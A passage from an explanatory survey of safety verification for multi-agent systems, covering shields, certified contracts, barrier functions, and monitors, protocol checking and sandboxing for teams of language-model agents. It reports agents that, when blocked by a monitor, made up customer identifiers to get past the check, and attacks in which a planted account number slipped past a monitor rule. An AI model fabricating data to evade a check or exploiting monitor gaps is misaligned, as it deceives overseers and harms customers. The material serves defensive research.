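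A central shield has to be computed before it can be split into local ones. Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling (2024) compute the local shields directly in *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems*. Their main example is a platoon of ten cars, in which the environment drives the front car and a separate agent drives each of the other nine. Each agent observes its own speed, the speed of the car ahead and the gap between the two cars, which must stay above 0 and below 200 metres.

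A car in the middle can't guarantee a safe gap to the car in front by itself. The car behind might hit it, and the collision would stop both cars, leaving the middle car unable to control the gap ahead. Brorholt and colleagues solve this by establishing guarantees in a fixed order, so that none depends on a later one. The rear car has no car behind it, so its shield can guarantee, without any assumptions, that it never hits the car in front. The software then computes the next car's shield on the assumption that nothing will hit it from behind, and continues up the line.

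Local shields take far less computation than a central one. For a platoon of three cars, Brorholt and colleagues stopped computing a central shield after 12 hours, when it was less than 3% complete. When they reduced the maximum gap to 50 metres, the central shield took 78 minutes and the local shields took 3 seconds. One local shield for the full range took 6.5 seconds, and all nine agents could use copies of it.

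Safety reduced performance, which was measured as the total distance between cars, where lower is better. The best shielded policies scored 26,435. A training method that used penalties instead of shields once reached 16,854, but its cars drove very close together and risked crashing.

Designers have to write the promises by hand, which Brorholt and colleagues call an art. They also need to put the promises in order. If the cars drove around a circular track, each would have another car behind it, so no car's promise could come first.

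### Promises that rely on each other

Adalat and colleagues certify all the promises at once, so no order is needed. Their two-agent game is small enough to show the whole procedure. Only the pair (1,1) is unsafe, and (1,0) has the highest reward. Independent shields allow each agent only 0, which rules out (1,0). The promise "agent 2 always picks 0" should make (1,0) available again, and the software has to prove that this is safe.

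A contract assigns each agent one local obligation, which is a safety property in temporal logic about events relevant to that agent. Here agent 2's obligation is $\Box(p_2 = 0)$, where $p_2$ is its choice, and agent 1's is trivially true.

The software translates each obligation into a monitor, a small automaton that reads events and moves between a finite number of states. Agent 2's monitor has two states, "kept" and "broken". If agent 2 picks 1, the monitor moves to "broken" and stays there. Agent 1's monitor always stays in "kept".

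Next, the software forms the product of the world and the monitors. Each product state consists of a world state and the current state of every monitor, for example "the last choices were (1,0), and agent 2's promise is kept".

The software then deletes states in passes, as in the safety game, with one extra demand. A central shield only needs one safe joint action in each state. Separate shields need a non-empty set of permitted actions, or mask, for each agent, such that every combination is safe. If $W_k$ contains the states left after $k$ passes, and $\text{Post}(x, a)$ contains the states that joint action $a$ can lead to from $x$, then

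$$W_{k+1} = \{\, x : \text{no promise is broken in } x, \text{ and some } R = R^1 \times \dots \times R^n \text{ has } \text{Post}(x,a) \subseteq W_k \text{ for all } a \in R \,\}.$$

$W_0$ contains every state, and each $R^i$ is a possible mask for agent $i$. The passes end at the greatest fixed point, the largest set of states within which separate masks can keep the team. In the game, the first pass deletes all states with a broken promise. The next pass deletes nothing, because the masks $\{0,1\}$ for agent 1 and $\{0\}$ for agent 2 keep the promise whichever allowed actions the agents choose. The team can now play (0,0) or (1,0) but still not (1,1), so it has recovered its best safe action.

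The software certifies a contract if it meets two conditions:

1. The obligations together imply the team's specification. In the game, $\Box(p_2 = 0)$ implies $\Box\,\neg(p_1 = 1 \wedge p_2 = 1)$.
2. The starting state belongs to the greatest fixed point.

These are machine-checked versions of sufficiency and feasibility, the conditions that hand-written roles must meet. A contract that lets both agents pick anything is not sufficient. A promise that robot 2 will always stay out of the doorway is not feasible if robot 2 starts there.

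An ordered method could handle this game too, since agent 2's promise doesn't depend on agent 1. The circular track is different because each car promises not to hit the car ahead, and can keep that promise only while the car behind keeps its own. Arguing that car A keeps its promise because car B does, and that B does because A does, is circular and doesn't rule out both breaking their promises at once.

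The proof by Adalat and colleagues instead works forward in time. No promise is broken at the start. If none is broken at step $t$, the team is in the greatest fixed point, and every combination of actions the masks permit keeps it there, so no promise is broken at step $t+1$ either. The cars can rely on each other because the software has checked all their permitted actions together and no promise can be the first to fail.

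The disadvantage is that the product includes the joint state of the whole team, so someone has to analyse the agents together beforehand, even though they can act without communicating. Brorholt and colleagues shielded nine agents, whereas Adalat and colleagues tested teams of two or three. The number of possible mask combinations also grows quickly. With three agents and five actions each, a single state has $31^3$, or 29,791.

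### A runner and two door holders

In a larger example, called Pressure Plate, three agents move on a grid of 7 by 4 cells with two doors. A door is open only while its assigned holder stands on its plate. The third agent, the runner, has to pass both doors to reach the goal. Until somebody has reached the goal, the runner must never be in or beyond a door without a way back:

$$\Box \bigwedge_{k=0}^{1} \big( (\neg Z \wedge (I_k \vee A_k)) \rightarrow B_k \big).$$

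$Z$ means that the team has reached the goal, $I_k$ that the runner is in door $k$, $A_k$ that it is past the door, and $B_k$ that it can still get back.

An independent shield for the runner has to assume that a holder may step off its plate at any moment. It must therefore keep the runner out of every doorway, so the runner can't reach the goal. The certified contract requires each holder not to leave its plate before the goal is reached, and the runner's obligation is the specification itself. Under this contract, the runner's mask lets it through a door that a holder is keeping open.

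This contract does not require a holder to go to its plate, so a team that never moves satisfies it. Any useful behavior has to come from training.

### Searching for contracts

Adalat and colleagues also automate some of the work of writing promises. Before training, their software lists contracts made of short formulas and certifies as many as it can.

| Task | Contracts considered | Certified | Do independent shields exist for the specification? |
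|---|---|---|---|
| Car platoon | 12,001 | 22 | Yes |
| Level-Based Foraging: agents collect food together | 4,097 | 390 | Yes |
| Flatland: trains share a single track | 4,097 | 337 | Yes |
| Connector: agents lay routes across a grid | 4,097 | 81 | No |
| RWARE: robots queue in a warehouse | 1,369 | 16 | No |
| Pressure Plate | 2 | 1 | No |

In the routing task, an agent needs its reserved route to stay clear, but it can't force a teammate off that route. In the warehouse described earlier, an empty robot can't always clear the way by itself. None of the contracts retained for the warehouse demanded more than the specification, so certifying the robots' masks together seems to have been enough. Pressure Plate is a better demonstration of what a contract can do than of the search, because the software considered only two contracts for it.

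During training, the software then chooses among the certified contracts. The agents use one contract for five or ten episodes while the software records the team's reward, and it favours contracts that have done well or that it has rarely tried. A poor choice reduces the team's reward but not its safety. Adalat and colleagues prove that if some certified contract permits the best safe policy, the best policy available under the certified contracts is equally good, but they don't prove that training will find that policy.

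In the experiments, contracts improved reward wherever independent shields were also available, and brought it close to the reward of a centrally controlled, shielded team. Each result comes from only three training runs. Adalat and colleagues note that a stricter contract can make useful coordination easier to learn, so the most permissive certified contract isn't necessarily the best.

### What the safety theorem assumes

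The theorem applies to a finite model, which must match the real system exactly in which outcomes are possible after each joint action and which of the events in the formulas are true in each state. For safety alone, the model can include extra outcomes, which only make the masks more cautious than necessary, but a missing outcome invalidates the proof. If a robot's wheels can slip and carry it into the doorway, the model has to include that, however rarely it happens. The software may then report that no contract can be certified.

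The run must also start in a state the certificate covers. If someone restarts the robots after a power cut while one of them is halfway through the door, their starting state may be outside the greatest fixed point.

Each agent must be able to compute its own mask from the active contract and what it has observed. This is easier in the formal model, which gives every policy the full state of the world, than for robots with separate cameras. If robot 2's mask depends on whether robot 1 has left the doorway, and a wall hides robot 1, robot 2 doesn't know which mask to apply. The designers would have to add a sensor or a signal, or use a contract in which robot 2's mask depends only on what it can see.

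Finally, the team can change contracts only between episodes. Suppose one contract makes robot 1 wait and another makes robot 2 wait. If the robots switch at different moments, each may act under the contract that makes the other wait, so both advance. Even if they switch at the same moment, a robot already in the doorway may be unable to meet its new contract. A team that operates continuously therefore needs safe points at which to restart.

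### Limits on probability

Shields of this kind treat a one-in-a-million outcome like one that happens every time. An earlier approach, *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Quantitatively Verified Constraints* (Riley, 2022), avoids this by deriving constraints from an abstract probabilistic model of the task, in which a state might be a room rather than an exact position. A model checker looks for plans that satisfy requirements written in the probabilistic logic PCTL and offer good trade-offs between objectives such as risk and battery use. The agents must follow the chosen plan during and after training, but they can learn the detailed movements within it.

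For example, suppose each crossing of room A carries a 2% risk of damage and each crossing of room B carries a 0.4% risk. The team has to cross twice, with a total risk of at most 1%. Two crossings of B carry a risk of about 0.8%, while any plan that includes A exceeds the limit. The robots are therefore constrained to use room B, and they learn how to drive through it during training. Riley applied the method to patrols that avoid radiation, to three agents collecting flags in rooms with surveillance cameras, and to search and rescue. The result depends on accurate probabilities. If the risk of crossing B is actually 0.6%, two crossings exceed the limit even though the robots obey every constraint.

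Newer contracts require a team to complete tasks with a given probability. *Assume/Guarantee Contracts for the Compositional Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning of Heterogeneous Teams* (Klukas and Neary, 2026) divides a team's task into subtasks, each with a time limit and a required probability of success. In one of its environments, a knight, a king and a rook move as in chess and press plates that open gates, so that the king can reach a throne. The algorithm assigns subtasks to agents, trains the agents, measures how often they succeed and reassigns the subtasks if necessary. In the final tests on three benchmarks, with five training runs each, the teams succeeded every time.

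These contracts address liveness, which a shield leaves to training. They don't block individual actions, and they assume that idle agents can stay out of the others' way, which is easy in the chess environment because several pieces can occupy the same cell. If many subtasks must all succeed, each one's required probability of success also has to be high.

### Barrier functions for continuous motion

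Real robots don't move from cell to cell. A control barrier function is a shield for continuous motion, based on a function $h(x)$ that is at least zero in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. If the state changes at the rate $\dot{x} = f(x, u)$ under action $u$, the shield permits only actions for which

$$\nabla h(x) \cdot f(x,u) \;\ge\; -\alpha\, h(x),$$

where $\alpha$ is a positive constant. The left-hand side is the rate at which $h$ changes. Far from danger, $h$ may fall quickly. As it approaches zero, it has to fall more and more slowly, and at zero it may not fall at all. It follows that $h$ never drops below $h(x_0)e^{-\alpha t}$, where $x_0$ is the starting state, so a team that starts safe stays safe. The function is valid only if at least one available action satisfies the inequality in every safe state.

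Take two robots that choose their velocities $u_1$ and $u_2$ directly and must stay at least $r_s$ apart. With $h = \|p_1 - p_2\|^2 - r_s^2$, the inequality becomes

$$2\,(p_1 - p_2) \cdot (u_1 - u_2) \;\ge\; -\alpha \left( \|p_1 - p_2\|^2 - r_s^2 \right).$$

Let $r_s$ be 1 metre and $\alpha$ be 1 per second, and suppose the robots drive straight at each other. At a distance of 2 metres, they may approach at a combined speed of up to 0.75 metres per second. At 1.2 metres the limit is about 0.18, and at 1 metre it is zero.

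Written this way, the inequality depends on both robots' velocities. To act separately, each robot $i$ can take responsibility for half of it:

$$2\,(p_i - p_j) \cdot u_i \;\ge\; -\tfrac{\alpha}{2}\, h.$$

Adding the two robots' inequalities gives the original one. When the robots are 2 metres apart, each may approach at up to 0.375 metres per second, and needs to know only where the other is. This works like a contract, since each robot relies on the other to respect its half. The shield takes the learned policy's proposed velocity and finds the closest one that satisfies the inequality, which is a small optimisation problem that can be solved quickly. Sideways motion doesn't change the distance at that instant, so the robots can still steer around each other.

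With more robots, each neighbour adds another inequality. Robots that can stop instantly can always satisfy all of these inequalities by standing still. Robots with momentum need time to stop, so $h$ must account for their speed and braking distance, and the inequalities for two neighbours may conflict.

The proof also assumes that the shield corrects velocities continuously. With $\alpha = 2$, the robots may approach each other at a combined 1.5 metres per second when they are 2 metres apart. If their software updates only once per second, they can be half a metre apart before the next correction. Like any other shield against collisions, a barrier function also permits standoffs, so two robots that meet head-on in a narrow corridor can stop a metre apart and stay there.

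### Learned barriers

For complicated robots it is hard to find a suitable $h$ by hand, so researchers train a neural network to represent it, usually together with the policy. Garg and colleagues rate methods by whether their guarantees hold in theory and in practice. The guarantees of shielding methods hold in both, but those of learned barriers hold only in theory, because training checks the inequality at sampled states and the guarantee requires it at every state.

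Recent work focuses on extending learned barriers to larger and more varied teams. *Deep Equivariant Multi-Agent Control Barrier Functions* (2025) considers identical robots that each act on information about their neighbourhood. The method has to learn how to divide the team's safe set into separate sets for individual robots, because it isn't given that division. It also builds symmetry into the networks, so rotating the whole scene rotates the robots' actions with it, and training doesn't have to cover every orientation separately. *Capability-Conditioned Graph Control Barrier Functions for Zero-Shot Safe Navigation* (2026) aims to handle teams of robots with different capabilities without retraining for each new mix.

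Collision rates from tests of such methods are comparable only if the team size and the unit of measurement are the same. For example, if each robot collides in 0.1% of runs, a team of 1,000 averages one colliding robot per run.

A verifier could try to prove that a learned barrier satisfies its inequality throughout a region, using the same bound propagation and exact encodings it uses for policies. Where a hand-derived barrier exists, it is simpler for developers to let the trained network choose the velocities and keep the hand-derived inequality as the last filter before the motors, so that a mistake by the network delays the team instead of causing a collision.

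## What can be verified when the agents are language models?

The verifiers and shields described so far rely on small networks, short lists of actions and a world that someone can model. Language-model agents have none of these. Their networks have billions of weights, and their observations and actions are texts. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words), there are $10^{5000}$ possible prompts of 1,000 tokens. The agents' actions include tool calls, which are requests to run a program such as a database search or a payment. To shield such an agent, developers would need a model of everything its actions could lead to, but nobody can fully predict what a shell command will do to a company's servers or how a customer will answer an e-mail. Often the developers can't inspect the weights either, because the language model runs on another company's computers.

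Developers control the interface through which the agents act. Ordinary software delivers the agents' messages, runs their tools and manages locks, which give one agent at a time exclusive use of a resource. This software handles only a few kinds of events, so developers can write exact rules about them. For example, the rule "two agents never hold the same lock" has a precise meaning even if nobody knows what the agents will write in the file the lock protects.

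The common standards for these interfaces don't include such rules. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects agents to tools, and Agent2Agent (A2A) connects agents to each other. Albayaydh and Zhao (2026) point out in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* that the standards cover how messages travel and how agents find each other, but not whether the exchange leads to a good outcome.

### From a task description to a checked protocol

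Xia, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TraceFix*, apply model checking to the coordination of language-model teams. Their pipeline has six steps:

1. A language model, Claude Opus 4.6, reads a description of the task. It declares the agents, the locks and counters they share, and the channels between them. Each channel runs from one agent to another and allows only certain message labels, such as "submit" or "revise".
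2. A program checks the declaration for mistakes, such as a channel to an agent that doesn't exist.
3. Claude writes each agent's part of the protocol in PlusCal, a notation similar to ordinary program code. The steps include sending and receiving messages and taking and releasing locks.
4. A translator converts the protocol into TLA+, a formal language for concurrent systems, and the model checker TLC searches every state it can reach.
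5. If TLC finds a violation, it returns the sequence of steps that led there. Claude uses this counterexample to revise the protocol, and TLC checks it again.
6. Once TLC finds no violation, each agent gets its part of the protocol in its prompt. While the team runs, a monitor rejects any message or lock request outside the declared interface.

The third step avoids having to model a language model. Where an agent must make a judgement, such as whether to approve a draft, the protocol lists the options without specifying which one the agent will pick. TLC tries every option with every possible order of the other agents' steps. The result therefore holds whichever option the agent picks, as long as it is on the list.

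TLC checks the same few properties for every task. The most important is freedom from deadlock, a state in which agents wait for each other and none can continue:

$$\Box\,(\text{all agents have finished} \,\vee\, \text{some agent can act}).$$

The other properties are that two agents never hold the same lock at the same time and that, once all agents have finished, no lock is still held and no message is unread. TLC also checks that no channel ever contains more than a set number of messages (three by default), which keeps the search finite.

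All of these are safety properties, so a protocol in which every agent stops immediately would satisfy them.

### A deadlock and its repair

One of the test tasks involves a developer agent that merges new code and another agent, the CI runner, that builds and tests it. Two locks protect the code repository and the build server. In the first version of the protocol, the developer takes the repository lock and then the build-server lock, while the CI runner takes them in the opposite order. TLC found that this can happen:

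1. The developer takes the repository lock.
2. The CI runner takes the build-server lock.
3. The developer requests the build-server lock and waits for the CI runner to release it.
4. The CI runner requests the repository lock and waits for the developer to release it.

Neither agent can continue, and neither will release the lock it holds. Tests can easily miss this deadlock, because it happens only if one agent takes its first lock between the other's first and second. If each agent takes both locks, works and then releases both, the pair has 13 reachable states, only one of which is a deadlock. A model checker visits all 13, however unlikely some are.

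Claude fixed this by making each agent use only one lock. The developer takes and releases the repository lock, and the CI runner does the same with the build-server lock. Neither waits while holding a lock, so they can't block each other. Another standard repair is to have all agents take locks in the same order. Claude could already apply that pattern, and it solved all nine lock-only tasks on the first attempt.

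Messages caused more problems than locks. In a task to write a survey paper, a data analyst agent prepared figures for four researchers and stopped after handling one request from each. TLC found a 97-step sequence in which a reviewer asks one researcher for changes and the researcher asks for new figures, but the analyst has already finished. The researcher then waits for the analyst, the reviewer for the researcher, and the editor for the reviewer. In the repaired protocol, the analyst keeps accepting requests until every researcher reports being done. After a second repair fixed a similar mistake in the reviewer's part, TLC searched 7.7 million states and found no violation.

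### How the protocols performed

Xia and colleagues tested the pipeline on 48 tasks with three to seven agents, from software development to drug research. TLC verified 30 of the protocols (62.5%) at the first attempt and the rest after one to four repairs. Only four of the 16 hardest tasks passed at the first attempt. Deadlocks accounted for 20 of the 29 repairs. The final check took less than a minute for every task.

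They then ran teams of weaker models, gpt-5-mini and gpt-5-nano, on simulated versions of the tasks. Some runs included one or two injected faults, such as a failed tool call. The 3,456 runs compared four set-ups. In the first, the agents had the protocol in their prompts, and the monitor checked every message and lock request. In the second, the agents had the same kind of prompts and tools, but nothing checked their actions against the declared interface. In the third, a mediator program handled all locks and messages. In the fourth, the agents had only a shared chat room. The table gives the results for gpt-5-mini, with 432 runs per set-up. Livelock means that agents keep acting without making progress.

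| Set-up | All objectives met | Deadlock or livelock | Tool calls that hit a resource in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protocol and monitor | 81.5% | 8.8% | 3.2% |
| Protocol in the prompt only | 69.7% | 21.1% | 7.3% |
| Mediator | 44.7% | 4.5% | 1.9% |
| Chat room | 29.3% | 32.6% | 61.2% |

The mediator produced the fewest deadlocks but often left work unfinished, because it could not adapt when a tool failed unexpectedly. Agents with a monitor could still improvise with their tools.

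With the weaker gpt-5-nano, average completion fell by about 15 percentage points for the monitored and mediated teams and by 30 to 36 points for the others. Xia and colleagues attribute the difference to the verified protocol. But the teams in the second set-up also had prompts based on the protocol, so the comparison is stronger evidence that enforcing the protocol helps than that verifying it does.

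In a separate experiment, Xia and colleagues tested the effect of verification by comparing protocols that had passed TLC with versions that had failed, on 15 tasks and with the same monitor for both. Deadlock or livelock occurred in 31.1% of runs with the failed versions (42 of 135) and 14.1% with the verified ones (19 of 135). The difference was largest when the researchers injected faults. The 15 tasks presumably came from the 18 that needed repairs, since the others had no failed version to test. The average benefit over all 48 tasks would therefore be smaller.

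A deadlock may rarely show up in practice. Xia and colleagues ran the unrepaired protocol for the developer and the CI runner nine times, and none of the runs ended in deadlock or livelock. When tools failed, agents using that protocol met 79.2% of their objectives with one fault and 70.8% with two, while agents using the repaired protocol met all of them.

### Why verified teams still got stuck

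TLC proved that the repaired protocols have no deadlocks, yet about one run in seven still ended in deadlock or livelock. One reason is that the proof covers the protocol, which the agents don't have to follow. The monitor checks whether a channel, label or lock exists in the declared interface, but not whether the agent is using it at the right step. The repairs change the protocol but not the interface. If the interface still lets the developer agent take the build-server lock, a developer that departs from its prompt can recreate the original deadlock, and the monitor won't reject any of its actions.

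Xia and colleagues suggest giving the monitor a counter for each agent's current step, so it could also reject out-of-order requests. That would bring the running team much closer to the verified protocol. It might also make the agents less flexible, and inflexibility was the mediator's weakness.

TLC also didn't check for livelock or guarantee that the agents finish. Xia and colleagues left this out deliberately, because some valid protocols contain loops with no fixed end. For example, a reviewer may reject a draft any number of times, so a team could follow its protocol and still revise the same draft forever.

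In five cases, TLC ran out of time until the model allowed fewer waiting messages or simplified how the protocol handles retries. The simulated tasks kept the original retries, so in those cases the team could do things the verified model left out. Xia and colleagues found that verification helped less on such tasks.

The proof does not cover the quality of the work. A reviewer that approves every draft without reading it still sends the right messages in the right order. A protocol's economic properties can fail to carry over for a similar reason. Albayaydh and Zhao had agents bid in an auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid. In theory, bidding exactly what the item is worth to you is always optimal. One model did so in all 30 trials and the other in only one, although its bids were close to that value. The theorem about the auction is correct, but it describes what bidders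 should do, which a language model may not do.

### Rules about the order of tool calls

For some tasks, developers can do without a full protocol and write rules about which tool calls must come before others. Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, do this with a system called Agent-C. One of their examples is a shop assistant that must identify a customer before opening an order. With $\blacklozenge$ for "at some earlier point", the basic rule is

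$$\Box\,(\text{open order} \rightarrow \blacklozenge\,\text{customer identified}).$$

The full rule also requires that the order exist and belong to the identified customer. When the model proposes a tool call, Agent-C adds it to the record of earlier calls and uses a logic solver to check whether the extended record still satisfies the rules. If not, the call doesn't run and the model has to generate another. With open models, Agent-C can check and correct a call partway through, for instance by replacing a single argument.

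Unlike the shield for the braking robot, a gate like this doesn't need a model of what will happen next, because an agent that hasn't identified the customer can always comply by not opening the order. The method works for any rule that the agent can satisfy by refraining from an action. It can't enforce a duty to act, such as "report a data leak within an hour", because blocking calls doesn't make the agent send the report.

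Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C with simulated customers of a shop and an airline. Conformance is how well agents follow the rules, and utility is the share of tasks they complete successfully while following them.

| Model | Conformance | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.4% → 100% | 71.8% → 75.2% |
| GPT-5 | 83.7% → 100% | 66.1% → 70.6% |

A working gate should produce 100% conformance, for the same reason that role filters at full hardness produced no violations. The score means that no executed call broke a written rule, but the agents still failed about a quarter of the tasks with one model and 29% with the other.

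It also doesn't mean the written rules match the shop's policy. The policy lets customers identify themselves by e-mail address or by name and postcode, but the rule printed in the paper accepts only an e-mail lookup, so an agent following it would have to turn away some legitimate customers. Another policy requires refunds to go to the original payment method or an existing gift card. The printed rule accepts any payment method whose identifier contains "gift_card", so unless the refund tool does its own check, an agent could send money to someone else's card and still score 100%. Kamath and colleagues call this rule a faithful translation of the policy, which suggests that such gaps are easy to miss.

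Blocking unsafe calls can also leave an agent with no way to finish its task. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment on the same kind of customer-service tasks in which a monitor blocked up to 94% of unsafe actions. In most settings, the agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks both correctly and safely. When blocked, they often made up customer identifiers to get past the check. Agent-C's results were much better, perhaps because it has the model generate a compliant alternative. But the monitor experiment used two fairly small open models, which may explain part of the difference.

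### What the monitor must see and control

Ferrando (2026), in *One Monitor Does Not Fit All*, proves that a gate keeps a system within its rules under four conditions:

- Every action that has an effect passes through the gate.
- The gate handles actions one at a time, so that it checks each against what has actually happened.
- It rejects every action that would break a rule.
- A rejection, or a failure of the gate itself, stops the action.

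The proof works forward one action at a time, like the one for contracts.

The second condition needs some care when applied to a team. Suppose two agents share a budget of \$1,000 and each asks to spend \$600. If the gate approves both requests before either payment goes through, each was within the budget when checked, but together they exceed it. The first condition fails if an agent delegates work to another company's agent. The gate may receive progress reports from that agent, but Ferrando notes that these reports give no control over what the agent does.

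A monitor also needs enough information to distinguish permitted actions from forbidden ones. If one agent approves a deletion and another carries it out, a monitor that receives only the second agent's history has no record of the approval. If the log doesn't record which task an approval was for, the monitor can't distinguish an approved deletion from an unapproved one. Ferrando proves more generally that if two histories give a monitor the same information but require different answers, the monitor can't be right about both. It can reject both to be safe, but this also blocks legitimate work.

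Current logs often lack the information needed to check safety rules. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) applied five general rules, such as "nothing is deleted without earlier approval", to recorded runs from two security benchmarks. The rules flagged 71.8% of the attacks in one benchmark and 70.1% of the successful attacks in the other, but also 29.3% of harmless runs. Because the logs rarely recorded approvals, the rules flagged almost any deletion, payment or outgoing message. On banking tasks, they flagged 97.4% of successful attacks and 79.2% of harmless runs.

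More specific rules were better at distinguishing attacks from ordinary work, but attackers can exploit them. For example, if a rule allows payments only to accounts that appeared earlier in the log, an attacker can plant an account number in text that the agent reads. In tests by Kekatos and colleagues, one planted line got the attack past a simple check of this kind in 94% to 99% of the runs that the check would otherwise have flagged. Requiring the account number to come from a particular lookup stopped the attack without flagging more harmless runs.

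Some violations can be detected only by combining several kinds of information. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that plans medical evacuations. The agent requests a protective medical marking for an aircraft, plans a route across the front line, changes the cargo list and sends the aircraft across. Each call is permissible by itself, but a comment in the cargo list mentions ammunition, which a protected medical aircraft may not carry. Blocking the crossing requires combining the earlier request for the marking, the aircraft's location and the meaning of the comment. In simulations, three monitors working together stopped every attack with no observed false alarms, while any one or two of them let a substantial share through.

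The same approach could help with the two office agents that can leak card numbers only by acting together. A monitor with access to both agents' histories could block all outgoing e-mail after either agent has read a card number. That would stop this kind of leak if e-mail is the only way out, but it would also block many harmless messages.

### Where the research is concentrated

Dantas and colleagues sorted the 38 studies in their survey by what they contribute. Fifteen are about verification, ten about enforcement and eight about writing specifications, with one study counted in two groups. The other six are surveys or describe basic agent designs. Fifteen studies check a plan before the agent acts, which is the most common approach, and eight check during operation. Most methods that check in advance need a fixed workflow, but agents often decide their next step only after seeing the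 result of the last one. Thirteen studies use temporal logic, and only one uses a probabilistic model.

Very little of this work is about teams of agents. Dantas and colleagues compared seven verification and enforcement systems by the kinds of safety each addresses. Most cover the order of actions or the use of tools. None was fully evaluated on safety between agents, and only one, which checks diagrams of agent workflows, partly addresses it. Dantas and colleagues list verifying interactions among agents as an open problem.

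They consider specification the main bottleneck. On one benchmark, GPT-4o translated planning problems into a formal language with valid syntax 96.1% of the time, but only 24.8% of its translations had the right meaning. The best model trained for the task reached 34.2%. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and newer models may do much better, but a formula with valid syntax and the wrong meaning is still dangerous because a verifier will accept it.

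The counts are rough, since a later check found ten eligible studies that the original search had missed, and TraceFix isn't among the 38 either. Dantas and colleagues also rate the certainty of the evidence as very low for seven of the survey's nine main claims, including the claim about blocked agents that fail their tasks.

### How large teams operate in practice

Developers of large agent teams mostly rely on restricting and checking what agents do. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes an experiment at Anthropic in which 1,000 agents wrote a computer-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that $a^n + b^n = c^n$ has no solution in positive whole numbers when $n$ is greater than 2. Anthropic had already produced such a proof in 11 days, using dozens of agents directed by a researcher. The 1,000 agents took 28.7 hours without a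 researcher's direction, though they started with 47 proved results from the earlier project.

The team had one lead, which divided up the work, and 999 helpers. The agents used a shared database to claim tasks, exchange notes and record finished work. Each agent had its own copy of the project files and submitted its results to a common version. Apart from the division into lead and helpers, the agents had to decide how to organise the project.

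Four kinds of checks applied to them:

- Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual machine with no internet access. Its only connection to the outside was a gateway to the model, the database and the shared files.
- A classifier checked every shell command and file edit before it ran.
- A separate monitor reviewed all the team's actions offline.
- A grader checked submitted proofs with Lean, a programming language in which a computer verifies each step of a proof.

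The last of these is a formal guarantee about the team's product. If the theorem is stated correctly and Lean accepts the proof, the result holds even if the agents coordinated badly or tried to cheat. Few other tasks have such a complete test. Lean doesn't check whether an agent did something harmful while working on the proof, so the other checks are still needed. The sandbox limits what agents can reach, provided that it and the gateway have no exploitable flaws. The classifier can make mistakes, so its approval is only evidence that a command is safe. Martin notes that no single layer of defence is enough to contain a team of agents.

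Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents work together efficiently when they can treat each other like tools, with well-defined inputs and outputs, and have more difficulty as long-lived peers with their own goals and no clear hierarchy. This fits the choice of a lead and helpers. Teams whose agents treat each other like tools should also be easier to verify, because their interfaces are simpler.

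Microsoft took a similar approach to restricting its Azure SRE Agent, which helps keep cloud services running. *If you want a secure AI agent, start restricting its environment* (Jaloza, 2026) reports that having people review the agent's actions made it safer but less autonomous, while giving it permanent credentials made it more autonomous but less safe. The developers compromised by moving control from the model into the software around it.

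Restrictions like these don't address errors of judgement that agents share. Suppose three agents review a program and each misses 10% of serious bugs. If their mistakes are independent, all three miss the same bug only 0.1% of the time. If they run on the same model and always make the same mistakes, the figure is 10%, even though every message between them is valid. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) lists shared weaknesses as one of six ways a team can fail even when one organisation controls all the agents. Others include agents reinforcing each other's errors and misjudging what their teammates know. The paper recommends testing in stages, starting with simulations and gradually exposing the team to situations where it could do harm. For the three reviewers, an early test could be to plant known bugs and count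 how often all three miss the same one.

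## What happens to a guarantee when the team or its surroundings change?

Tests and proofs cover the team as it was when someone examined it. Operators later add robots, replace one vendor's machine with another's, retrain a policy or move the team to a building with a slippery floor. Each of these changes can break a different assumption, so each needs a different remedy.

### When the number of agents changes

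The goal of parameterised verification is to prove a property for teams of every size at once. Designers describe one agent template, and the number of copies is the parameter.

One approach is to find a cutoff, a team size beyond which adding robots can't create a new way to violate the property being checked. Suppose robots may enter a doorway whenever it looks empty, and may also wait. Two robots can collide if they enter in the same step. If this happens in a team of fifty, the same two could have collided without the other 48. The cutoff for the property "no two robots are ever in the doorway together" is therefore two, so checking a team of two settles the question for every larger team.

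Other cutoffs are much larger. *Parameterized Verification of Systems with Global Synchronization and Guards* (Jaber, Jacobs and colleagues, 2020) describes a system in which one process goes round a loop of three states while the rest go round a loop of five. Every step uses up one process. A final state becomes reachable only when the two loops line up, which takes 16 steps and therefore 16 processes. Anyone who tested the system with 15 processes would conclude that the state is unreachable. Similar examples with loops of 7 and 11 states need 78 processes.

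Jaber and colleagues note that every such system has a cutoff for any given safety property, but no algorithm can always find it because the general verification problem is undecidable. They give conditions under which the cutoff is the number of processes in the forbidden situation. For example, if at most two smoke detectors may report a fire, the forbidden situation involves three detectors, so under these conditions it would be enough to check a team of three.

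Proving a property for teams of every size can be easier than proving it for a single size. *Deciding the existence of cut-off in parameterized rendez-vous networks* (2020) explains that when the number of participants isn't fixed, a search for a failure can add as many as it needs.

In *SMT-based Safety Verification of Parameterised Multi-Agent Systems*, Felli, Gianola and Montali (2020) avoid cutoffs. Their software searches backwards from the forbidden situation, leaving the number of agents open, until it reaches a possible starting state or finds no new states. In their example, robots attacking a target must pass one of two waypoints. A cannon blocks one waypoint with a pulse and fires at the other. If each shot is certain to hit only one robot, a lone attacker never gets through, but two that arrive together might.

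The result depends on an easily overlooked modelling choice, which is whether every agent able to take part in a shared event must do so. If they all must, the shot destroys every robot at the waypoint, and the target is safe from any number of attackers. If only some must, that guarantee no longer holds. In the first kind of model, the software's "safe" results are reliable, but an "unsafe" result may be a false alarm. In the second, both results are reliable, but the search may never finish unless the rules meet an extra condition.

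### A colony that has to guard itself

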